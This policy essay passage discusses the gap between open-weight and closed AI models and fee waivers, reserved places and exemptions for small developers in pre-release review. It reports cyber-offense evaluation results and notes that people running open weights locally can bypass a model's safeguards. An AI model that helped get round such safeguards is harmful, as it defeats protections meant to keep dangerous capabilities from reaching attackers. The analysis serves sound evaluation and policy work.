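Testing smaller developers' models would matter much less if only the largest developers could build dangerous ones. Developer size does track capability to some extent, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The most capable models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

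Kimi K3 came closer on another test, however. The task was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems, which are common.

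How long open-weight models take to catch up depends on how researchers measure the gap. To compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, CAISI (2026) treated models like students and test tasks like exam questions. It gave each model a capability score θ (theta) and each task a difficulty score δ (delta), and assumed that the chance of success was:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a more capable model succeeds more often. CAISI chose the scores that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap was only about two months. CAISI's tests included some that DeepSeek could not have seen, so CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate.

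Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, instead used METR's data on the length of software tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy. In the table, the two GLM-5.2 figures each show the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the American model it matched.

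| Source | What it compared | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks only | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |

The gap is smaller still on some narrow tasks. A Security, an Israeli company, had models search purpose-built websites for hidden flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It also cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This was one company's test on its own system, it included no Anthropic model, and the costs left out parts of a full scan.

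With a gap of four to eight months, an ability that worried evaluators in a closed model in February may appear by autumn in a model anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off its newest models in June because they ran on servers under its control. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers or make their owners install a safer version. CAISI also pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well these resist cleverly worded prompts. Evaluators can therefore prevent harm from an open-weight model only by finding its dangerous abilities before release.

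The danger is limited because the largest open-weight models need expensive equipment. Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below the leading model on a common capability index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. A lone amateur probably couldn't run Kimi K3 at home, but a criminal group or a government could rent the machines.

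A developer's size roughly predicts who will reach a new ability first, but it is a poor guide to who can release a model that can't be recalled. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised rate in July 2026, yet its GLM-5.2 matched the cyber performance of an Anthropic model four months older. A reviewer that ranked models by risk would probably put some small developers' models near the front of the queue.

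### Waivers, reserved places and exemptions

The FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first drug. To qualify, the company and its affiliates must have fewer than 500 employees in total, and the company must not already sell an approved drug. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, close to the $5 million in the example. A company can use the waiver only once, so the number of waivers depends on how many new companies submit a first drug.

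The waiver would suit AI less well than drugs, because a drug company may take years to develop a second product, while an AI developer could use its only waiver and have another model ready a few months later. A limit on the number of employees would also let some very rich companies qualify, because a few hundred people can build a frontier model if they have enough money for computing power. A limit that combined revenue, investment and spending on computing would be harder to get around. The rule would have to count affiliates toward the limit, as the FDA does, or a large developer could submit its model through a small company it controlled.

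The FDA's waiver removes the fee for an ordinary review and doesn't move the company ahead of others. If an AI reviewer waived its priority fee for small developers, they would move ahead of others without bringing in any money for extra evaluators. Suppose a reviewer needs $10 million a year to provide ten priority reviews. If all ten developers pay, each owes $1 million. If four have a waiver, the other six owe about $1.67 million each. A federal agency limited to full-cost pricing probably couldn't charge those six the extra amount without permission from Congress.

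Under Article 62 of the European Union's AI Act, fees for the third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems must take account of small and medium-sized companies' needs, with reductions in proportion to their size, the size of their market and other relevant factors. These graduated reductions avoid the sudden jump in cost that a company faces when it hires its 500th employee. But the provision covers systems for high-risk uses, such as certain biometric tools, and does not set up a review of frontier models before release.

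The Act does not set a percentage, and fees fully proportional to revenue would be absurdly low for small developers. If a developer with $65 billion in revenue paid $5 million, one with $50 million would pay about $3,850. A private evaluator would lose money on almost every hour of that review and would have reason to keep its best staff for larger clients, so the small developer's cheap review might be slow or superficial. A public fund could remove this incentive by paying the evaluator the difference, but taxpayers or the industry would have to supply the money.

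Reserving places for small developers would address their wait directly. The AI Act similarly requires EU member states to give small companies priority access to regulatory "sandboxes", where developers can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. In the queueing example, the team does about 13 reviews a year. It could reserve three of them for developers below a certain size, and large developers could not take those places by paying for priority.

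Small developers may not have models ready when their reserved places come up. Each unused place would leave the review team idle for about three weeks while other developers waited. The reviewer could offer unclaimed places to everyone a month ahead, but a small developer whose training ran late would lose its place. Reserving places would also put a harmless model from a small company ahead of a dangerous one from a large company, unless the reviewer kept the right to change the order for safety reasons.

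Of the possible remedies, exempting developers by size saves them the most money but creates the most risk for everyone else. Z.ai's revenue roughly doubled every year but totaled only about $184 million for 2023 to 2025, far below the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold for ongoing outside assessment. A similar American company with a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would therefore be exempt. A short, free screening of every new model, followed by a full review of the few that turn out to be capable enough, would be a better response to the reasonable arguments that supporters of the threshold could make, which are that a start-up can't afford constant outside assessment and that most small developers never come near the frontier.

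Such a screening could happen between a model's launch as an online service and the release of its weights, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot began offering the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British institute and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, when the company could still have changed its plans. A reviewer could ask every open-weight developer for a similar interval, which would cost a small company far less than a $5 million fee. But the interval has to be long enough, and a week is too short for many biological tests. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited the two institutes to a selection of cyber tests. While review is voluntary, a developer could also skip the interval and publish the weights on the first day.
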